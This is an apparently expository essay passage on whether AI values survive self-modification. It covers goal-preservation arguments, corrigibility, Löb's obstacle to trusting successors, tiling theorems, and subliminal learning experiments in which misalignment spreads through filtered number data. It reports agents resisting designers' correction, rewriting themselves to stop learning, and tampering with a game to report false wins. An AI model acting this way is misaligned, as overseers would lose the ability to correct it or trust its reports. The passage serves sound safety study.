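Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature inside the model sometimes became more active before they detected any misalignment with their questions, and they suggest using such features as an early warning. A company could then stop a training run sooner, but it would still have to start the run to get the warning.

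Learning this late can be expensive. Suppose a company finishes training a large model, and its last tests before release show that the model often ignores the limits its users set. The tests would have protected the public, but the company would already have paid for the training. With a theory that could predict a system's values from its design, the company could have found the problem before spending the money.

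## Can a general theory ensure that values survive self-modification?

Tests before release can show what a system values at that time. If the system can rewrite its own code or build its successor, its values also have to survive those changes. According to one well-known argument, they will survive because the system itself will protect them.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to keep their goals, among other tendencies, unless somebody deliberately counteracts this. Suppose an agent that wants to cure malaria could rewrite itself to want to win at chess instead. It would refuse, because it still cares about malaria when it makes the decision, and after the change it would stop working on malaria. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument in 2001.

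In a talk about his paper, Omohundro also claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on the same architecture as it learned and improved itself. If so, a theory of that architecture would eventually apply to all of them, however different they were at first. But a designer still couldn't use the theory to work out what a system values, because each system would keep the goals it already had.

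### When an agent keeps its goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument holds. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives every situation the highest possible score.

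Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it has ten games left. It will win six if it keeps its goal, but only one if it replaces the goal, because it will then no longer care about winning.

| How the agent evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| By its present goal, assuming it will play as well as before | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
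| By its present goal, foreseeing that it will play worse | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues call these agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. The ignorant agent has the right goal but doesn't take into account that changing itself will change what it does, so it might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent gives an action $a$ the value

$$Q(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{now}}+\gamma V_{\text{now}}^{\pi_{\text{next}}}\big]$$

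Here $u_{\text{now}}$ is how good the next step is by the agent's present goal, and $V_{\text{now}}$ is how good everything after that is by the same goal. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. The policy $\pi_{\text{next}}$ is the one the agent will actually follow after the action, which reflects any change it has made to itself.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions, every later version of it will also choose the best actions, as judged by the original goal. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this condition, so their result holds even if the agent chooses at random between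 equally good options.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. It also assumes that nothing outside the agent reacts to the modification, which may be false. An agent that expects blackmail might achieve its present goals better if it rewrote itself to hate giving in, as long as the blackmailers could see the change. Omohundro also recognised that some exceptional systems would want to change their goals. Even an agent that keeps its goal could cheat in other ways. For example, the chess agent might tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins.

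Preserving an agent's goals also preserves any mistakes in them. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct those mistakes. If they planned for its goals to improve as it learned about people, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because it judges the later goals by its present ones and finds them worse. By contrast, Yudkowsky wanted a perfect Friendly AI to redesign itself if a later researcher showed that the whole approach to friendliness had been wrong.

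Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction like this. Soares and Fallenstein explain why two obvious ways to make an agent corrigible fail. An agent that is uncertain about morality and learns from people may accept new moral views, but it would still resist changes to the way it learns them. An agent penalized for deception has a reason to find ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

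### Löb's theorem

A realistic agent has to foresee the effects of changing itself, but it can't do this in detail if the change makes it more intelligent. If it could work out everything its successor would do, the successor wouldn't be more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Vingean principle* in 2013, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI general running a whole war. Engineers could check that the drone obeys the rules of engagement, but nobody could list the general's decisions in advance.

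The agent therefore has to trust its successor on the basis of general facts, such as how the successor makes decisions. For software that must not fail, such as an autopilot, engineers often use formal proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that do the same, and found an obstacle:

1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Building a successor is one such action.
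2. The successor will follow the same rule and use the same proof system, meaning the same axioms and rules of logic. The agent knows that the successor will act only when this system proves the action safe.
3. To conclude that the successor's actions really will be safe, the agent also needs to prove that whatever the system proves safe is safe.
4. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules this out for any consistent system that can do basic arithmetic, unless the system can already prove that every action is safe.

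If we write $\Box P$ for "the system proves $P$", Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P\to P,\ \text{then it proves } P$$

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if I prove $P$, then $P$ is true" only when it can prove $P$ itself. Suppose $P$ is "it is safe to mix these two chemicals". If the agent could prove that its safety proofs are always right, it could prove "if I prove that mixing these chemicals is safe, then it is safe". It could then prove that mixing them is safe, even if they would explode. It could prove any other action safe in the same way.

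The proof of the theorem uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself: "If the system proves $L$, then $P$." If the system proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L$, the statement that it proves $L$, and from these two it proves $P$. This argument can be formalized within the system, so the system proves $\Box L\to\Box P$. If it also proves $\Box P\to P$, then it proves $\Box L\to P$, which is $L$. Since it proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L$, and therefore $P$.

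The agent's remaining options are to check all its successor's actions in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out, or to refuse to build the successor. The successor may be safe, and an outside observer may have good reason to trust it, but the agent can't establish that the successor is safe by its own standard of proof.

The obstacle matters less if engineers don't need such a general guarantee. Engineers proved the seL4 operating system correct without first proving that their logic was sound. They could keep the part of an AI that approves changes fixed while the rest improves. The AI would then never have to approve a new proof system, but people would have to trust the fixed part, and any mistake in it would be permanent.

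### Partial solutions and what they cost

One solution is for each successor to use a weaker proof system. We can make a system stronger by adding an axiom that whatever the old system proves is true. An agent with the stronger system can then trust a successor that uses the old one. But if the first agent's system was built by adding 100 such axioms in turn, its successor's can have at most 99. The hundredth successor's system would have none, so it couldn't approve a successor that uses the same system. Each successor is supposed to be more capable, but it would have to rely on weaker mathematics.

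Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that an agent could prove that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving safety directly. This seems to avoid the third step in the argument, because the agent doesn't have to show that the proofs are right, but somebody else still needs a reason to believe them.

Trust of this kind can also go wrong. Yudkowsky described an agent that has to press a button at some point, but doesn't care when. It builds a successor, trusting it to make sure the button gets pressed. Each successor reasons the same way and builds another, so none of them ever presses it. A good method has to let agents trust their successors without allowing this.

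Another possibility is to settle for high probability instead of proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in a 2013 post that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the related problems carry over to early versions of probabilistic logic. Also in 2013, Paul Christiano and others found a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. However, the system can know its own probabilities only approximately, and no real computer could carry out the method.

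Small risks also add up over many changes. If each change has an independent 99.9% chance of preserving an agent's values, the chance that they survive a thousand changes is only about 37%. For that chance to be 99%, each change would need about a 99.999% chance of preserving them.

A further problem is that ordinary probability theory assumes you already know everything that follows from what you know. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. You may know exactly how the machine works but not where the ball will come out, because you haven't had time to work it out. An agent considering a more intelligent successor is in the same position, because it can read the successor's code without being able to work out what the code will do.

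Scott Garrabrant and others developed *logical induction* for this kind of uncertainty in 2016. A logical inductor works like a betting market on mathematical statements, with the prices as probabilities. A bet that the trillionth digit of pi is 7 might cost 10 cents until somebody calculates the digit, and then pay a dollar if the digit is 7. The prices must not allow any trader with a strategy that is reasonably fast to compute to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns to make good predictions about mathematics and its own beliefs.

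These guarantees mostly concern the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The inductor also has no suitable method for making decisions. Demski and Martín Soto had tried to add one, but this did not lead to a proof that an agent would trust its successors.

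### Trust without proof

Demski and colleagues define trust as follows: an agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it could modify the other agent but doesn't prefer to. A set of properties *tiles* if agents with those properties never want to change them, so the properties repeat over time like tiles on a floor. This definition of trust also covers people's trust in an AI system, and corrigibility, where an AI system trusts people enough not to interfere when they want to change it or switch it off.

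An agent may want to rewrite itself even if it wants to keep its goals. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands on heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands on tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $0.5\times100-0.5\times10=45$ dollars on average. Once you see heads, paying just costs you $10. An agent that decides after the toss would refuse, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself to pay.

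*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by having the agent make the choice it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The agent therefore pays and has no reason to rewrite itself. In one version, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. But they don't find this very satisfying, because no real agent could plan everything at once, and one that did would make no later decisions that it needed to trust.

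In another version, the agent makes each decision separately. This is more realistic, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice and can't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it pressed red the first time, the expected payoff is $4 for pressing red and $2 for pressing green. It therefore presses red, but it would get more if it always pressed green, so it has a reason to modify itself.

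Demski and colleagues' most interesting theorem gives conditions under which this second kind of agent also has no reason to modify itself. The agent knows how it will decide later but not what it will do, which is consistent with the Vingean principle. The conditions are strict, however. Each modification can change only one response and can't lead to further modifications. The agent must also expect its later choice to be at least as good as the best one available. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

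*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to do without this last condition. If the agent has to find the best policy overall, the proposal requires it to explore its environment. This could be a serious drawback, since Lattimore's exploring version of AIXI had to take actions that it expected to be very harmful.

Demski and colleagues describe their results as preliminary sketches, and say such theorems have a long way to go before they can offer much practical advice. They also acknowledge that perhaps no learning agent can find out from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it would have to wait forever to see all the consequences.

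### Networks without a written goal

Most of this theory is about agents with a utility function that somebody could read, copy into a successor and protect. A trained network has billions of weights, and nobody can identify the ones that contain its goals. An exact copy of the weights would keep the network's values but also its abilities, so improving the network requires changing the weights or training new ones.

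Training can change values and skills together, as it did when models trained on insecure code became hostile on other subjects. A network that wanted its successor to keep its values might therefore recognise that a change in them would be bad by its present standards but, like the people who trained it, be unable to tell which changes to the weights would cause one. This would make it closer to Everitt's ignorant agent than to the realistic one. According to *Embedded Agency*, one of the main obstacles to a theory of agents is that an agent must reason about itself as just another physical object. A network that can't interpret its own weights has this problem in an extreme form.

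In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others showed that the effects of training can be hard to foresee. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't purely numbers in the right format, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned an animal.

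Bad values spread in the same way. Cloud's team made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate numbers. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of innocent questions. Copies trained on an ordinary model's numbers did so less than 1% of the time.

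The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. One exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had the same starting weights. The numbers therefore didn't contain general information about owls that any model could learn from.

Cloud and his colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Call the model that produces the data the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. Suppose they start with the same weights, and a little training then changes the teacher's weights by $d$. For a given input, let $g$ be how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $g\cdot d$. If the student takes a training step with learning rate $\eta$ to reduce this difference, its weights change by $\eta(g\cdot d)g$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

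$$\eta\,(g\cdot d)\,(g\cdot d)=\eta\,(g\cdot d)^2$$

A square is never negative, so a small enough step can't move the student's weights against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. For example, if $d=(2,1)$, $g=(1,1)$ and $\eta=0.1$, the student's weights change by $(0.3, 0.3)$. Both weights move in the same direction as the teacher's, even if the first one mainly affects what the model says about owls and the input was a list of numbers. If the student had started with different weights from the teacher, the gap between their outputs would partly reflect those differences, and reducing it might not move the student towards the teacher's values.

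This is a problem for theories that consider only the data, because the same numbers can pass on a love of owls to one network and not to another. Adding the architecture isn't enough either, since Cloud's team found in a small experiment with image classifiers that the effect depended on shared starting weights even when the architecture was the same. The theorem applies to any network that learns in this way, so a general theory could explain the effect if it took the starting weights as an input. Pluralists could still take the experiment as evidence that each family of models needs its own theory of how values spread. The theorem also covers only a small training step, and doesn't predict which traits will spread or how strongly after a long training run.

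A company that trains a new model on an older model's output can't rely on reading that output to find out what the new model will learn from it. If both models have the same starting weights, the new one may pick up bad values that nobody can see in the data. Using different starting weights largely avoids this, but then the company can't count on the old model's good values spreading this way either.

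### Models that help to build their successors

AI systems already help develop new ones. Anthropic, for example, has said that Claude writes much of the company's code.

Unlike an agent that freely rewrites its own code, Claude proposes changes that people can still reject. But if Claude chooses training data or designs tests, its values could affect the next model's through many small decisions that each look reasonable. None of the theorems about self-modification covers a process shared between people, a network and a training run. For now, Anthropic has to test each new model's values, and at least some of those tests should come from people or systems that the previous model couldn't influence.
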